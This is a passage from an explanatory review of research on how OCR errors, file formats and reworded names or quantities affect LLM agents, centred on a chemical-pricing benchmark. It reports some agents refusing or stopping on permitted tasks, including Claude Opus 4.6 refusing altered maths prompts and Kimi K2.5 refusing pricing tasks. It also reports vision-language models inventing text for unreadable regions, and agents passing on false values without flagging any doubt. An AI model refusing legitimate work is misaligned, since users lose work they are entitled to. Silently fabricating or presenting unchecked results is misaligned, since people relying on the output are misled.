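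The likely reason is that a reader can often infer a damaged common word from the rest of the sentence, but can rarely infer a surname or a price. Losses can also grow when a system must first find the right passage. In *When Good OCR Is Not Enough* (2026), OCR was 82.9 percent accurate on one type of document, but only 53.0 percent of the answers based on it were correct.

### Fluent errors

Traditional OCR programs make little use of the meaning of a text, so their mistakes are often easy to spot. Vision-language models, which take an image and generate text, also draw on what they have learned about likely wording. In Nguyen and Zang's example, a traditional program wrote "bv" for "by" and a vision-language model wrote "has" for "had". A spellchecker would catch only "bv". In printed German, 30 percent of the letter errors made by general vision-language models produced another real word,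 compared with 4 percent for traditional programs. Printed English was an exception, with 14 percent for the vision-language models and 18 percent for traditional programs.

ChemCost's character errors and damaged Unicode resemble the older, more visible kind of OCR error. A purchasing agent working from a vision-language model's transcription might abstain less often and price the wrong chemical more often, although ChemCost didn't test this.

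Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, printed deliberately altered words in clear type and had 15 systems transcribe the pages. Some models wrote "problem" where "prbolem" was printed. Of the errors GPT-5.4-mini made on words with scrambled letters, 24 percent restored the ordinary word. The figure was 59 percent for olmOCR-2-7B, a model made for documents. It was zero for both traditional programs and for Gemini-3-Flash, a vision-language model, so such models don't have to behave this way.

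When Lee and colleagues asked one small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, to read single highlighted words, it restored the original for only 4.9 percent of scrambled words and 6.0 percent of words with look-alike letters. It never did so when random letters had replaced the whole word, presumably because nothing was left to suggest the original. The scrambled words it restored all had seven letters or fewer, so most full chemical names would be too long for it to restore. The model's attention to the altered words increased, so it had apparently not just overlooked the changes. Scrambling about 5 percent of a page's characters also raised the model's error rate on the untouched words from 0.4 to 2.9 percent.

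A model can help by restoring a damaged word, as a chemist would by correcting "lodomethane" to "iodomethane", but it can also replace a correct name with a different one. Gardella, Mariño and colleagues' *When Low CER is Not Enough* (2026) reports such errors in a study of 175 documents from the archives of Uruguay's military dictatorship. The best vision-language model, Qwen 3.6, had a median CER of 1.7 percent, against 11.9 percent for Tesseract, a widely used traditional program. Yet vision-language models replaced people's names with other names, swapped one country for another and added names to lists, often where the original was clearly legible. The study doesn't count these errors, so it is hard to say how common they are. Each one adds only a few characters to the error count, but a wrong name matters because these documents serve as evidence in human rights investigations.

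The researchers had told the models to put a marker wherever the text was unreadable. One region of a page contained no recoverable text, but most of the models wrote plausible words there, and the words differed between models. An agent that receives only the transcription can't tell that the region was unreadable.

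## Why do renamed entities and altered quantities cause fewer abstentions?

A new name or a re-expressed quantity usually leaves an agent with something to look up or calculate, so the agent can keep working. "TEA" is a real abbreviation for a chemical that suppliers sell, whereas no chemist or catalogue uses "lodomethane" for anything. These changes also affect only one field at a time. The prompt in *Can Agents Price a Reaction?* gives each ingredient a line of this form, where MW is the molecular weight:

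`TEA | role: base | equiv: 2 | MW: 101.19 g/mol`

Renaming an entity changes only the first entry, and writing a quantity in a different form changes only the third, so the agent can still tell which part is the name and which is the amount.

### One name, two chemicals

Alias resolution means working out which chemical a name refers to. If the database lists the synonym, an ordinary search will find the chemical. Otherwise, the model may know another name from its training, such as N,N-diethylethanamine for triethylamine, and search for that. An agent with 40 steps has room for one or two extra searches.

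The trouble starts when a name has two meanings. TEA can be triethylamine, at 101.19 grams per mole, or triethanolamine, at 149.19. An agent that picks the wrong one gets a real record with a real price, and no later step is bound to fail. If the reaction needs 2 mmol, the two masses are

$$2 \times 0.10119 = 0.202\ \text{g} \quad\text{and}\quad 2 \times 0.14919 = 0.298\ \text{g}.$$

ChemCost tells agents to buy the smallest pack that covers the mass. If both chemicals come in the same sizes, the mix-up changes the pack only when one of those sizes lies between the two masses:

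| Packs on sale | Triethylamine (0.202 g) | Triethanolamine (0.298 g) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 g and 1 g | 0.25 g | 1 g |
| 1 g and 5 g | 1 g | 1 g |

The choice would move from a 1 g pack to a larger one only if the reaction used between 6.7 and 9.9 mmol of base, which is a lot for a reaction on ChemCost's 1 mmol scale. So the agent will often buy the wrong product in the right pack size. Whether the final cost is wrong then depends on how much the two prices differ.

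The molecular weight in the ingredient line can identify the chemical, because only triethylamine's record will match 101.19. But ChemCost's new names can also omit the prefixes that distinguish isomers, which are different arrangements of the same atoms. Without its number, "2-bromotoluene" could be any of three products with the same molecular weight.

There is some evidence that new names led agents to list the wrong chemicals. Across the five frontier agents, average precision (the share of listed ingredients that belong to the reaction) fell from 79.6 to 74.5 percent with new names, but rose slightly to 80.7 percent with re-expressed quantities. More than half of the fall came from Kimi K2.5, which dropped from 84.4 to 68.7 percent. However, the scoring program matches ingredients against a list of known synonyms, so it may also have rejected some correct answers that used unlisted names.

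Misleading matches occur in software too. In *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents*, Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026) rewrote code without changing what it did, then had agents fix bugs in it. One of their 14 kinds of rewrite renames variables. Another adds unused code with a name taken from the bug report, so a search for that name also finds code that never runs.

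Across 16 combinations of model, agent software and test, the success rate fell by up to 6.7 percentage points, and the fall was statistically significant in six. The agents also took up to 9.9 percent more steps, even where their success rates barely changed. Each altered version combined several kinds of rewrite, so the results don't show the effect of renaming alone. They do suggest that agents can usually work through such changes, though they may need more steps.

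### Converting a quantity and losing one

Some altered quantities only need to be converted back, such as from 5 mol% to 0.05 equivalents. ChemCost's prompt includes the conversion rule, so the agent only has to apply it. If it doesn't, the amount would be a hundred times too large.

Volumes are harder because the agent needs the liquid's density. Triethylamine has a density of about 0.726 g/mL, so 0.28 mL weighs

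$$0.28 \times 0.726 = 0.203\ \text{g},$$

or about 2 mmol. None of ChemCost's four tools is designed to look up densities. They find names, prices and molecular weights and do arithmetic, so the model will normally have to remember the density. If it assumes the density of water, it gets 0.28 g. It also needs to know the scale of the recipe, because 0.28 mL is two equivalents only if the recipe uses 1 mmol of the limiting reagent.

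Other changes remove information. "Ca. 1.3 equiv" is nearly as useful as the exact figure, but "excess" means only that there is more of the reagent than the reaction will use up. That could be 1.5 equivalents or 20, and no calculation can recover the original number. The agent has to assume a typical amount or decline to answer.

### Why a wrong mass may not matter

Even when the mass is lost, the price may not be. Under ChemCost's rule, an ingredient of mass $m$ costs

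$$q(m) = \text{price of the smallest pack of size } s \ge m,$$

as long as one pack is enough. The cost stays flat as the mass rises, then jumps when the mass passes a pack size. If the smallest pack is 1 g, an agent that calculates 0.25 g instead of 0.15 g still buys the same pack. If the smallest pack of triethylamine is 5 g, it covers anything up to 49 equivalents, so even "excess" probably gives the right price.

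This protection fails when an error is large enough to change what the agent has to buy. Tetrakis(triphenylphosphine)palladium, a common catalyst, weighs 1,155.6 grams per mole, so 5 mol% comes to 0.058 g on ChemCost's scale. An agent that overestimates this amount tenfold calculates 0.58 g and still buys a 1 g pack. If it reads 5 mol% as 5 equivalents, it calculates 5.8 g and has to buy far more of an expensive product.

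The scoring also provides some protection because CTA@10 accepts a 10 percent error in the final cost. A pack that costs twice as much as the correct one does no harm if the correct one was only 5 percent of the total.

Pack sizes may therefore explain why re-expressed quantities had little effect on most agents' accuracy. This is an inference from the purchasing rule, and ChemCost doesn't test it. The researchers could not isolate errors in mass because the agents did not reliably report the masses they calculated.

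The records of pack choices don't help much either. On clean inputs, GPT-5's recorded choices followed the rule for only 1.8 percent of the ingredients whose prices it had looked up, yet 24.7 percent of its final costs were within 10 percent of the correct value. The records probably omit many of the packs it used. Pack sizes also can't explain why Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each lost about eight points while the other four frontier agents lost little or nothing, because all six had the same packs available.

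If the inference is right, ChemCost's results for quantities won't carry over to tasks where the answer varies continuously with the amount. A patient who receives 0.25 mg of a drug instead of 0.15 mg gets 67 percent too much. If a product is priced by weight, the same mistake makes the bill 67 percent too high. In engineering, errors can grow. A steel rod that is 10 percent too thin has a cross-sectional area 19 percent too small.

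### The same chemistry question in other words

ChemDIRT, the 2026 chemistry test by Inae and colleagues, gives a broader view of how names and wording affect models, though it doesn't involve tools or purchasing. It contains 4,484 examples in 33 task settings, from counting carbon atoms to predicting a reaction's product. The researchers tested 23 models, some general and some specialized in chemistry.

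For most tasks, GPT-5 Pro drafted ten wordings of the question. The researchers checked that all ten were equivalent and used the first four. In eight tasks, they also gave each molecule in two notations, its systematic name and SMILES, which writes the atoms and their connections as a string. For example, triethylamine in SMILES is `CCN(CC)CC`.

Yes-or-no questions and counts are scored by accuracy, predicted molecules by exact and partial matches, and numerical answers by measures of error. Consistency is measured by the standard deviation of each model's score across different wordings, or combinations of wording and notation. This can miss some inconsistency, because a model may get the same score on two wordings while answering different questions correctly.

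These are the results for three newer models on three of the tasks, as average accuracy in percent, plus or minus the standard deviation across the four wordings:

| Model | Does the molecule enter the brain? | Is it active against HIV? | Balancing a chemical equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 79.9 ± 3.7 | 72.5 ± 2.3 | 87.5 ± 4.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 80.9 ± 2.3 | 59.3 ± 5.7 | 59.5 ± 5.7 |
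| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52.5 ± 8.9 | 61.3 ± 11.8 | 74.5 ± 20.3 |

Wording had its largest effects on ClinTox, a task that asks whether a drug failed clinical trials because it was toxic. Depending on the wording, GPT-5.6 Luna's accuracy ranged from 23.6 to 89.9 percent, and Llama 3's from 9.5 to 90.5 percent.

The new wording seems to have switched Llama 3 from nearly always giving one answer to nearly always giving the other, so its result probably doesn't mean that it understood one wording and misunderstood another. Its lowest and highest scores, equivalent to 14 and 134 of the 148 drug molecules, add up to 100 percent. A model that gave the same answer for every molecule would get exactly one of these scores if 14 molecules had one correct answer and 134 had the other. Several other models averaged exactly 9.5 or 90.5 percent with no variation between wordings, which fits this explanation.

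It also means that a consistent score can be worthless. Gemma 2 scored 90.5 percent on all four wordings, presumably without judging the individual drugs. A model that always gave the more common answer would score about 77 percent on the brain question and 70 percent on the HIV question, and the best scores in those two columns are only slightly higher.

Notation had smaller effects, and they didn't all go the same way. Kale-Chem, a chemistry model, was 27.3 points more accurate with systematic names than with SMILES at judging whether two descriptions referred to the same molecule. Mistral was 16.3 points better with names at counting rings, but Llama 2 was 13.3 points better with SMILES at comparing molecules for similarity. The researchers picked these cases to illustrate the effect, so they aren't typical.

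ChemDIRT supports the idea that rewording a question can change a model's answer, but provides little evidence about abstention. It marks a model as "unable to complete" a task only when every response is missing or unusable. It also limits responses to 128 tokens, or 256 for models that write out their reasoning, so some answers may be missing because the response reached the limit.

### New names and numbers in mathematics problems

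*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 school math word problems into templates and made 50 versions of each, with new names and numbers but the same solution steps. Across the 25 models tested, scores stayed close to the originals when only the names changed, and fell further when the numbers did. The drop for GPT-4o, one of the strongest models at the time, was negligible. The researchers suspected that models were matching patterns from their training instead of reasoning.

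Changing the numbers in these problems normally changes the correct answer, as when a character has 58 kiwis instead of 44, whereas ChemCost's re-expressed quantities, such as 5 mol% for 0.05 equivalents, leave it the same. The new problem may also have harder arithmetic. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) found that the new versions did contain larger numbers overall. When they retested 20 of the original models, only eight showed a statistically significant change in accuracy, and four of those changes were no longer significant once they accounted for the larger numbers.

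However, an average over random versions can hide the worst cases. In *LPDS*, Mondorf, Bell and colleagues (2026) searched for the names and numbers most likely to make a model fail, by looking for versions where its working differed most from its working on versions it had solved. Accuracy fell by up to five times as much as with random versions. The models were from the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Phi-4 families, so newer ones may be less susceptible.

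Newer models seem less affected, at least by random changes. In *MGSM-Pro* (2026), which uses problems in several languages, new names lowered the accuracy of Gemini 3.0 Pro by an average of 1.8 points, compared with 4.7 for DeepSeek V3. New numbers combined with irrelevant information lowered the accuracy of every model except Gemini 3.0 Pro by at least 6.5 points, but this result doesn't separate the effect of the numbers from that of the irrelevant information.

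Having a model write a program to do the arithmetic doesn't necessarily help. In *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026), which used problems from GSM-Symbolic, this method was the least robust to new names and numbers. The model could already do the arithmetic reliably by reasoning step by step in words. If a model sets up a problem incorrectly, the program will still run and return a precise number. Likewise, a purchasing agent that sends the wrong mass to its calculator can get a precise but wrong answer.

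### A wrong answer or no answer

When names or quantities are changed, an agent can usually still reach an answer, even if it is wrong. An unreadable name is more likely to stop the agent early. Changed names and quantities would therefore probably cause more confident errors, while unreadable names would cause more missing answers.

Some mathematics results link format changes to abstention. When Długosz and colleagues changed the format of the worked examples in the prompt, Llama 3 8B returned many empty answers. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) altered the structure of the text in competition problems, and Claude Opus 4.6 refused most of the prompts that required it to manipulate symbols. Its accuracy fell by 52 percent on average, while GPT-5.4's fell by only 3 percent, so the altered text did not make refusals inevitable.

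ChemCost supports only half of the expected pattern. Its agents did usually keep going when names or quantities changed, as abstention rose by no more than 6 points. But there is no sign of a large increase in wrong prices. Every task ends in a correct price, a wrong price or no price, so

$$\text{rise in wrong prices} = \text{fall in accuracy} - \text{rise in abstention}.$$

Renaming entities lowered average accuracy by 1.6 points, and re-expressing quantities lowered it by 0.9. Unless abstention fell, the share of wrong prices can't have risen by more than those amounts. These limits are rough because the accuracy and abstention rates seem to come from different numbers of reactions. Still, they suggest that the agents mostly resolved the new names and quantities correctly, or made mistakes too small to affect the price.

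## Do other studies find that format matters most?

Other studies disagree on whether format does the most harm. The strongest contrary result comes from AgentDiff, where rewording a question changed agents' answers far more often than rearranging it did. A study of uploaded files found large effects from file format alone. Some studies of scanned documents attribute the harm to misread characters, and others to lost structure. Much of the disagreement is probably because the research teams changed different things and set their systems different tasks.

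### Rewording and rearranging questions

Zhang and Guo tested ten models on three sets of questions: school mathematics, competition mathematics and factual questions that require combining several documents. Each model did each set both by reasoning step by step before answering and by working in a ReAct loop. Each combination of model, question set and method is a "cell". This gives 60 cells, and eight more compare different sources of rewordings, for a total of 68.

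The researchers altered each question in five ways. A paraphrase rewrote the whole question, and a synonym edit replaced two or three common verbs or adjectives. The other edits reordered the sentences, changed the layout, or added an irrelevant sentence (a distractor). The agents answered about 11,150 altered questions. Five versions of each of the 1,530 originals would make only 7,650, so some questions presumably had extra versions.

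The inconsistency rate measures how often an agent changed its answer. For an edit of type $o$, it is

$$\mathrm{IR}_o = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[a_{o,i}\neq a_i],$$

where $a_i$ is the agent's answer to the original question $i$ and $a_{o,i}$ is its answer to the altered version. The term $\mathbf{1}[\ldots]$ is 1 if the two answers differ and 0 if they match. The main result is the gap between the average rate for the two kinds of rewording and the average rate for the three changes of presentation:

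$$\Delta = \frac{\mathrm{IR}_{\text{paraphrase}}+\mathrm{IR}_{\text{synonym}}}{2}-\frac{\mathrm{IR}_{\text{order}}+\mathrm{IR}_{\text{layout}}+\mathrm{IR}_{\text{distractor}}}{3}.$$

For example, suppose an agent changes 40 percent of its answers after a paraphrase and 30 percent after a synonym edit, but 15, 5 and 25 percent after the other three edits. The average is 35 percent for the first two edits and 15 percent for the other three, so the gap is 20 percentage points.

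This rate measures stability, not accuracy. An agent that answers 12 to the original question and 14 to the altered one counts as inconsistent even if 14 is correct. The rate also has no separate category for missing answers, so it can't show whether an edit makes agents abstain.

The gap averaged 19.69 points across the 68 cells and was positive in 64 of them. Because some edits change more text than others, Zhang and Guo sorted the altered questions within each cell by the share of characters changed, then kept equal numbers of rewordings and presentation changes at each level. Without this matching, the gap was 18.90 points.

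However, the matching may have removed most of the layout edits. Layout edits changed the text much less on average (an edit distance of 0.078, relative to text length) than synonym edits (0.257) or paraphrases (0.480). Few rewordings change the text so little, so most layout edits would have had no match. The matched comparison may therefore be mainly between rewordings and edits that reorder sentences or add distractors.

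AgentDiff's result is also consistent with ChemCost's, because the two tested different changes. ChemCost replaced names, while AgentDiff's layout edits left names and numbers intact and its paraphrases were meant to keep the names.

### How solid is the AgentDiff gap?

The size of the gap depends heavily on one family of models. In the 48 cells without Qwen models, it averaged 11.10 points. The other 20 cells must therefore have averaged about

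$$\frac{68\times19.69-48\times11.10}{20}\approx 40\ \text{points}.$$

A small Qwen model also wrote the rewordings, and another Qwen model checked that they kept the meaning. If some rewordings changed the question, a different answer would be correct. Zhang and Guo had a model from another family repeat 1,486 of the Qwen judge's decisions, and the two agreed only moderately, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.50 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). With the second judge, the gap was positive in 20 of 36 cells.

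The researchers also tested Qwen2.5-14B, which they had kept out of the earlier analysis. The gap averaged only 1.08 points in the four cells where they expected to see it. When they pooled these cells with 12 earlier ones, the average gap was 10.0 points, but nearly all of it came from the earlier cells, where the gap averaged 13.0.

Those 12 belong to a group of 28 earlier cells, 14 of which had no positive gap. Only 4 of the 68 cells in the main result had no positive gap, so the 28 can't be a subset of the 68 with the same scores.

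Zhang and Guo compared the new model's runs step by step and found that rewordings usually didn't change its first action, but made its later reasoning drift further from the original than presentation changes did. They call this "stealth divergence". The drift seems to have had little effect on this model's final answers, since the gap was so small.

AgentDiff is decent evidence that rewording disrupts small models more than harmless changes in presentation do. Seven of its ten models have nine billion parameters or fewer, so it provides less evidence about frontier agents.

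### The same record in four file formats

Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Not as Sweet by Another Name*, found that format can matter a great deal even when every name and number is intact. They uploaded the same records to commercial document services from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba as four types of file: plain text, Markdown (text with simple marks for headings and lists), JSON (labeled fields in brackets) and CSV (a table with commas between the columns).

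The test had 250 cases from each of four sets: medical exam questions, patient records that the team had assembled, decisions that might reveal discrimination, and credit card histories. Each service processed each case three times in each format, for a total of 48,000 runs. In 41.33 percent of cases, the decision differed between at least two formats. The average share ranged from 15 percent for the discrimination questions to 62 percent for the credit card histories.

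A model behind such a service doesn't receive the file itself. Software identifies the file type, extracts the contents, may cut them into pieces, and passes the result to the model. Suppose a plain text file contains the sentence "Patient A has a leg fracture and does odd jobs." The CSV version might be:

```
patient,symptom,occupation
A,leg fracture,odd jobs
```

The facts are the same, but the occupation now has its own column, like the symptom, and the values depend on the header for their meaning. If the software separates a row from its header or passes on only part of the table, the model loses information that is still in the file. OpenAI's service uses a programming environment to extract a file's contents, while Anthropic's and Google's insert the extracted text into the model's context.

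In one of the study's cases, GPT-4o had to decide which of two patients should receive care first. It cited a leg fracture and gave them equal priority when the case was in plain text, but it cited the words "odd jobs" and "employee" and put one patient ahead when the case was in a CSV file. The researchers saw only each service's inputs and outputs, so they couldn't tell which processing step caused such changes.

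CSV caused the most trouble overall, but its effect depended on the service and the task. The table compares it with plain text on the two sets that have correct answers:

| Service | Medical exam: accuracy (points) | Medical exam: decisions changed (%) | Patient records: accuracy (points) | Patient records: decisions changed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (GPT-4o) | −52.3 | 65.7 | −28.8 | 29.8 |
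| Anthropic (Claude Haiku 4.5) | −25.2 | 74.3 | −11.6 | 22.9 |
| Google (Gemini 2.0 Flash) | −1.2 | 14.2 | −3.8 | 13.9 |
| Alibaba (Qwen-Long) | +1.6 | 20.1 | −56.0 | 56.0 |

The paper's abstract gives the largest fall in accuracy as 53.63 percent, but its main text gives 56.00. The detailed results support the main text, showing a fall of 56.00 points for Alibaba's service on the patient records.

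Some changed decisions don't lower accuracy. For Anthropic's service on the medical exam, 74.3 percent of decisions changed but accuracy fell by only 25.2 points, so many of the changes replaced one wrong answer with another or corrected a mistake. For Alibaba's service on the patient records, however, accuracy fell by as much as the share of decisions that changed, so every change must have turned a correct decision into a wrong one.

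Some of the 41.33 percent may be due to chance. A case counts if any of its four versions gets a different decision. If each version had an independent 5 percent chance of a random error, about 19 percent of cases would count even if format had no effect.

Markdown looks almost the same as plain text, so switching between them gives a rough estimate of how many decisions change by chance. On the medical exam, switching from plain text to Markdown changed 2 to 7 percent of decisions, while switching to CSV changed 14 to 74 percent, so chance can't explain most of CSV's effect.

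CSV also made some services less consistent. With CSV, OpenAI's service reached the same decision in all three runs for only 14 percent of the patient records, compared with more than 95 percent in each of the other formats.

Even an unchanged decision could rest on different facts. The researchers asked each service to list the evidence for its decision. In a quarter of cases, this evidence differed substantially between formats, and in more than a third of those cases, the decision stayed the same.

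The study measured changed decisions, so it provides little evidence about abstention. The researchers excluded Excel files because Google's service returned errors when reading them, which is probably the study's closest example of an agent giving no answer because of the format. The models are also well behind the best current ones, and newer services may read tables better.

### Questions about scanned documents

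Recognition errors can do more harm than formatting differences when a system has to find its own evidence. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search program finds passages in a collection of documents and a language model answers from them. In *OCR Hinders RAG* (2024), Zhang, Zhang and colleagues tested recognition errors and formatting differences separately, with 8,498 questions about 8,561 pages.

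As recognition errors went from mild to severe, performance fell by nearly half for most of the search programs and language models. Formatting differences, such as stray markup or a different way of writing a table, mainly affected questions about tables, formulas and charts, reducing performance by up to 12.7 percent in search and 9.1 percent in answering. They hardly affected questions about ordinary text.

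Recognition errors hurt both search programs, the one that matched words and the one that compared meanings. A search that tolerates different wording may therefore still fail on garbled text. The study's language models were early versions of Qwen2 and Llama 3.1, so its numbers are now mainly of historical interest.

*Retrieval or Representation?* (2026) also points to recognition errors. It shows that better transcription alone closes most of the performance gap for word-matching search on multilingual and visually complex documents. Researchers had attributed that gap to the matching method.

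Lost structure matters more in *When Good OCR Is Not Enough*, which used 570 difficult documents from industry. For some of the document types, the table shows how well OCR programs transcribed the documents and how often a RAG system using the transcriptions answered correctly. Both figures are averages over several OCR programs.

| Document type | OCR accuracy (%) | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
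| Pages with watermarks | 80.5 | 90.2 |
| Pages with busy backgrounds | 77.4 | 88.7 |
| Tables that continue across pages | 40.7 | 63.8 |
| Old books with unusual reading orders | 42.8 | 50.2 |
| Very long pages | 23.6 | 42.6 |
| Text whose color or styling carries meaning | 82.9 | 53.0 |

Watermarks and busy backgrounds damage some characters but leave the page's structure intact, so the model can often use the surrounding text to fill in what is missing. The researchers conclude that broken structure is often harder to compensate for than damaged characters. However, the documents with broken structure also had much lower OCR accuracy, so they may have been harder simply because they contained more errors.

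The last row is stronger evidence that format can matter on its own. One contract set a deadline of sixty days and a penalty of $2,000 a day, with the old terms of ninety days and $5,000 crossed out. The OCR program read every character correctly but dropped the crossing-out, which left "ninety (90) sixty (60) days". The language model's answer didn't identify which terms applied and attributed the confusion to drafting errors. For documents of this type, one OCR program's output reduced correct answers by 41 points but search success by only 11, because the system usually found the right passage and then misread it.

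Damaged characters don't necessarily make a model abstain either. In an example from *From Pixels to Pairs*, an OCR program read the receipt date 7/6/2016 as "7/0z018". Qwen2.5-7B returned 7/02/2018 instead of reporting that the date was unreadable. No later step had to match the date against a database, so nothing exposed the mistake.

### Altered information and failed tools

In AgentPerturb, Xu and colleagues tested 12 kinds of change to the information itself. They made it incomplete, cluttered or false in each of four parts of an agent's input: the user's request, the written procedures, the notes carried over from earlier work and the descriptions of tools. Ten models lost an average of 21.8 percent of their score on professional tasks and 26.4 percent on software tasks.

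The agent could ask for necessary information that was missing. In one task about a company takeover, its notes lacked a figure it needed to calculate a value, and a simulated user supplied the figure if asked. ChemCost's instructions forbid such questions, so an agent missing a figure there has to infer it or give up.

The most harmful kind of change depended on the type of task. On the professional tasks, the five models with complete results for each kind of change lost the most performance from changes to the procedures and from irrelevant additions. On the software tasks, they lost the most when the user's request was missing something.

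Some of the false tool descriptions resemble ChemCost's misread names. The researchers changed the capitalization of a tool's name or added a hyphen, but didn't change the tool. An agent that uses the false name gets an error, much as a search for "lodomethane" finds nothing. Successful runs of Tencent's Hunyuan-3-High cost the most when the tool descriptions were false, and in some runs the agent kept guessing how to call the tool.

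Across all 12 kinds of change, Hunyuan's successful runs used 73 percent more tokens on average than its successful clean runs, but the median hardly changed. Most runs were about as long as before, and a few became very long.

Of the changes to tools, rewriting a tool's description did the most harm. It lowered Hunyuan's success rate by 21 points, while removing a tool lowered it by 5 and adding one that didn't exist lowered it by 4. A rewritten description might say, for example, that the tool could read only certain types of file. A false description doesn't cause an error message, so the agent has no obvious reason to doubt it. Each figure comes from only about 20 tasks, so the exact sizes of the drops are uncertain.

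Xu and colleagues read 30 failed runs of DeepSeek V4 Flash. In 27 of them, the model's output contained no statement that a value or conclusion might be wrong. Two more contained passing doubt, and none contained any suspicion that someone had altered the input. The most common error, found in 13 runs, was accepting a false value and carrying it into the final result.

Only one of the 30 runs resembled abstention. In that run, the agent noticed a problem, concluded that it couldn't finish and stopped without asking the user or checking the source. The researchers selected only failures, so the sample can't show how often agents notice an altered input and recover. Still, it suggests that plausible false information mostly leads agents to produce wrong results rather than none.

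*AgentNoiseBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared problems in users' instructions with problems in tool results. Across 24 models, these problems lowered the average score by 20.8 percent. The researchers tuned them to harm one strong model, OpenAI's o3, as much as possible, so ordinary problems would probably lower scores less.

Noisy tool results generally lower an agent's success rate more than noisy instructions do. On one set of customer service tasks, GPT-5.2 succeeded 81 percent of the time with clean input, 72 percent with noisy instructions and 61 percent with noisy tool results. On another set, both kinds of noise lowered its success rate from 53 to 45 percent.

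Tool calls that failed outright did the most harm overall. Wang, Chen and colleagues suggest that a model can often work out what a badly worded request means, but can't work out what a tool would have returned. This may help explain ChemCost's results, because a garbled name is a small problem in the input but can make a tool call fail.

### Typing errors and spoken wording

In *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?*, Hu, Segura and colleagues (2026) also found that wording mattered more than misspelling. They applied HIVE, their set of changes that imitate typing errors and dictated text, to problems in mathematics, programming and general knowledge. Although the title refers to agents, they tested five small language models that answered directly, without using tools.

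Typing errors lowered scores by an average of 3.0 percent, while six kinds of spoken or dictated wording lowered them by 9.7 percent. The largest drop, 24.1 percent, came from a dictation program's compressed version of the question. Some of these compressed versions had lost part of the question. For the versions that still asked the same thing, the drop was 14.9 percent.

The harm from typing errors depended mainly on how many of the original tokens remained. Doubling a letter or dropping a space did little harm, while replacing a letter with a random one did more. Accuracy hardly changed until about 12 percent of the words contained a typing error, then fell quickly.

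HIVE didn't put typing errors in numbers, so it couldn't show the effect of changing 3 grams to 8 grams. A misspelled name in a mathematics problem is usually harmless, because the model doesn't have to look the person up.

Hu and colleagues also ran the same clean questions twice, and 7.5 percent of the answers changed. This check is useful for any study that counts changed answers, although the rate will differ between models and tasks.

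### Comparing the studies

The next table shows how the tests differ. "Exact lookup" means that a program has to find a name or other key that matches the agent's text.

| Study | What the researchers changed | Were characters intact? | Was exact lookup needed? | Main outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Can Agents Price a Reaction?* (format noise) | Layout, misread characters and damaged Unicode together | No | Probably, to find chemicals and prices | Many more missing answers |
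| Zhang and Guo | Wording, sentence order, layout and irrelevant text | Yes, in names and numbers | Apparently not | Changed answers |
| Zhang, Cheng and colleagues | File format | Yes, in the uploaded file | No | Changed decisions, many of them wrong |
| Zhang, Zhang and colleagues | Recognition errors or formatting, separately | Only with formatting changes | No, search ranked passages by similarity | Failed searches and wrong answers |
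| *When Good OCR Is Not Enough* | OCR output from difficult documents | Often not | No, search ranked passages by similarity | Wrong answers |
| Xu and colleagues | Missing, irrelevant or false information | Mostly, but the content changed | Sometimes, for tool names | Failed tasks, rarely abandoned in the audited runs |
| Wang, Chen and colleagues | User instructions and tool results | Mostly, but the content changed | Depended on the tool | Failed tasks |
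| Hu and colleagues | Typing errors and spoken wording | Numbers only, with typing errors | No | Lower accuracy |

Of these studies, only ChemCost treats missing answers as a main outcome, so the others neither confirm nor contradict its 26.3-point rise in abstention. The studies do disagree about which changes harm answers most. AgentDiff and HIVE find that wording changes do more harm than layout changes or misspellings, while ChemCost finds that format noise does far more harm than new names.

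The need for exact lookup is a plausible explanation. In AgentDiff and HIVE, the model can work around a strange layout or a misspelled word because it only has to understand the question. In ChemCost, the agent also has to find the right record, which a garbled name can prevent.

However, exact lookup can't explain all of the harm. CSV files did great harm with no damaged characters and nothing to look up, and the contract became unreadable only because it lost its crossed-out text. A page's layout shows which words belong together and which ones count, and a model may lose that information even if it can read every word. Some of ChemCost's losses may have the same cause, since its format noise also turned separate fields into prose.

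None of these studies tests layout and character errors separately in a task that needs exact lookup. Researchers could give agents each ChemCost reaction in four versions, as fields or as prose, with and without misread characters, and run each version with both a strict search tool and one that tolerates misspellings. If failed lookups cause most of the abstentions, the misread characters should do much less harm with the tolerant tool. If the main problem is working out which amount belongs to which chemical, prose should do about the same harm with either tool.

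## Why does format noise lead agents to give no answer?

Format noise probably leads to missing answers in several ways, and no experiment has measured them separately. A likely starting point is a damaged name that the search tool can't match. Some agents then keep searching until they run out of steps, some decline to answer, and many just stop.

### How the runs ended

*Can Agents Price a Reaction?* sorts the unanswered tasks under format noise by how the run ended:

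| Agent | Unanswered tasks (of 121) | How they ended |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 36 | Mostly budget exhaustion |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 65 | About 95% active non-completion |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69 | About 95% active non-completion |
| Kimi K2.5 | 84 | 71% explicit refusal, 29% budget exhaustion |
| GPT-5 | 91 | A mixture of active non-completion and explicit refusal |

The counts come from the published abstention rates and assume that each agent attempted 121 reactions, as the percentages suggest. On that assumption, Kimi K2.5 refused to answer on 60 reactions and exhausted its budget on 24.

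Most runs ended before the agent ran out of steps. Even if running out of steps ended all 36 of DeepSeek V4 Pro's unanswered tasks, Kimi K2.5's 24, and the remaining 5 percent from Qwen3.5-Plus and Claude Sonnet 4.6, that would account for about 67 of the 345 runs, or a fifth.

In an invented example of such a run, the agent receives the sentence "Phenol (1 equiv), Na2CO3 (2 equiv) and CH3l (1.2 equiv) gave anisole in 85% yield." CH3l should end in a capital i, not a lowercase L, because the chemical is iodomethane. The agent finds prices for phenol and sodium carbonate, but `get_supplier_quotes("CH3l")` returns nothing.

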